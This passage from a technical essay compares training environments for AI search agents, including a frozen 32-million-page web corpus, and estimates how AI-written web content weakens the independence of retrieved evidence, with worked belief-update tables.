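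The builders of a fictional world know which statements about it are true, so they could include false documents. *MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for a corpus of real pages. Some sets of documents would show findings changing over time, with an early paper reporting a result, a correction withdrawing it and a later study partly confirming it. The corpus would also include fabricated articles in the style of prestigious journals, and groups of credible sources that disagree. The researchers have only planned these experiments. A language model would write the false articles, and if they shared a recognizable style, the agent might learn to spot the style instead of checking the claims.

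### Real pages in a closed environment

The training environment in *LiteResearcher*, also described as a "virtual world", is a frozen corpus of about 32 million real web pages from over a million domains, with its own search engine and page reader. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites *LiteResearcher* as a parallel effort.

| Environment | Where the facts come from | Who writes the pages |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | About 1,000 invented databases | A simulator, during training |
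| SearchGym | An invented graph of about 3,600 entities | A language model, before training |
| *PhantomEnvironments* | Rules that generate fictional people | Templates |
| *LiteResearcher* | About 32 million real web pages | The pages' original authors |

LiteResearcher uses a language model to write questions about Wikipedia and BBC News articles. It then deletes each question's source article from the corpus and adds related pages from the live web. The agent therefore has to find the fact on a different page, which makes its evidence more independent of the answer key. Some questions also require the agent to check a claim against several sources.

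Before each stage of training, the team has the current agent try every question eight times and drops those it gets right every time or never. The agent learns nothing from those questions under GRPO, so dropping them saves computing time. But this probably removes many of the questions where a document contradicts a belief that the agent holds firmly. If the agent has a 1% chance of following the document and getting the answer right, it will fail all eight tries 92.3% of the time, and the team will drop the question. The question could return in a later stage, but only if the agent has learned from other questions to revise its beliefs.

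The finished agent, with 4 billion parameters, scored 71.3% on GAIA using live search. AgentCPM-Explore, an agent of the same size trained on the live internet, scored 63.9% and did worse on all eight tests in the comparison. The two teams used different methods, so the training environment is only one possible reason for the gap.

Yu and colleagues criticize this kind of corpus because its information never updates or contradicts itself. The corpus doesn't update during training, but 32 million pages by different authors must disagree about many things, and an agent that checks several of them will sometimes find these disagreements.

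### How independent real documents are

Search results from real pages may not be independent of what the agent already believes, because the agent may have read the pages in its original training or a language model may have written them.

Frozen copies of Wikipedia often supply facts the model already knows. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen-3 with 8 billion parameters could correctly answer 33.4% of Natural Questions and 31.6% of HotpotQA without searching. These two datasets supply the training questions for ZeroSearch and Search-R1. For about a third of such questions, a Wikipedia page would therefore only confirm what a similar model already knows.

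This overlap is less harmful than a shared error, because the original article can still correct a model that remembers it wrongly. The agent sees fewer contradictions, but they are no less reliable.

Text written by language models is a bigger threat to independence, and it is becoming more common. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected between 2019 and August 2026. They combined two detectors of AI-written text and corrected for missed cases and false alarms. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. That share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025.

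The share of pages containing AI-written text was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as those of large institutions and platforms, and 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses and hobbyists. Government and university pages were also less likely to contain such text than .com pages. Five random pages would include at least one with AI-written text about three times in four, or a little under half the time if all five came from the best-connected sites. Search engines probably favor those sites, so the rate for an agent may be closer to the lower figure.

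The earlier worked example can give a rough idea of how much this matters. Assume, pessimistically, that every page with AI-written text shares the agent's errors as often as the simulator did, supporting a false belief 80% of the time, while other pages do so 10% of the time. The agent starts out 70% sure and reads one page that agrees with it:

| Source of the page | Share with AI-written text | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Belief after agreement |
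|---|---|---|---|
| Independent source | 0% | 9 | 0.95 |
| Most central sites | 11.6% | 5.0 | 0.92 |
| The web as a whole | 24% | 3.4 | 0.89 |
| Least central sites | 27.5% | 3.1 | 0.88 |
| Simulator with shared errors | 100% | 1.1 | 0.72 |

Even under this assumption, agreement from a live web page is much better evidence than agreement from the simulator. When a page contradicts the agent, the odds still favor following the page by about three to one. With these figures, training would not reward the agent for keeping a contradicted belief until the share of AI-written pages reached about 95%.

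The assumption is pessimistic because the 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. A shop owner who has a model polish a list of opening hours still supplies the hours. AI-written pages also come from many models, whose errors won't always match the agent's. The figures would be worse for topics covered mostly by small sites, or where a few models have repeated the same mistake many times.

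A frozen corpus is as independent of language models as its sources were when it was collected. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 uses predates the spread of AI-written text, so it is out of date but contains almost no such text. A corpus of recent pages, like LiteResearcher's, would contain roughly as much AI-written text as the live web did when the pages were collected.

Visokay and colleagues point out that the same pages also go into the training text of later models. A future agent could therefore learn a false belief from an AI-written page and then find the same page when it searches.
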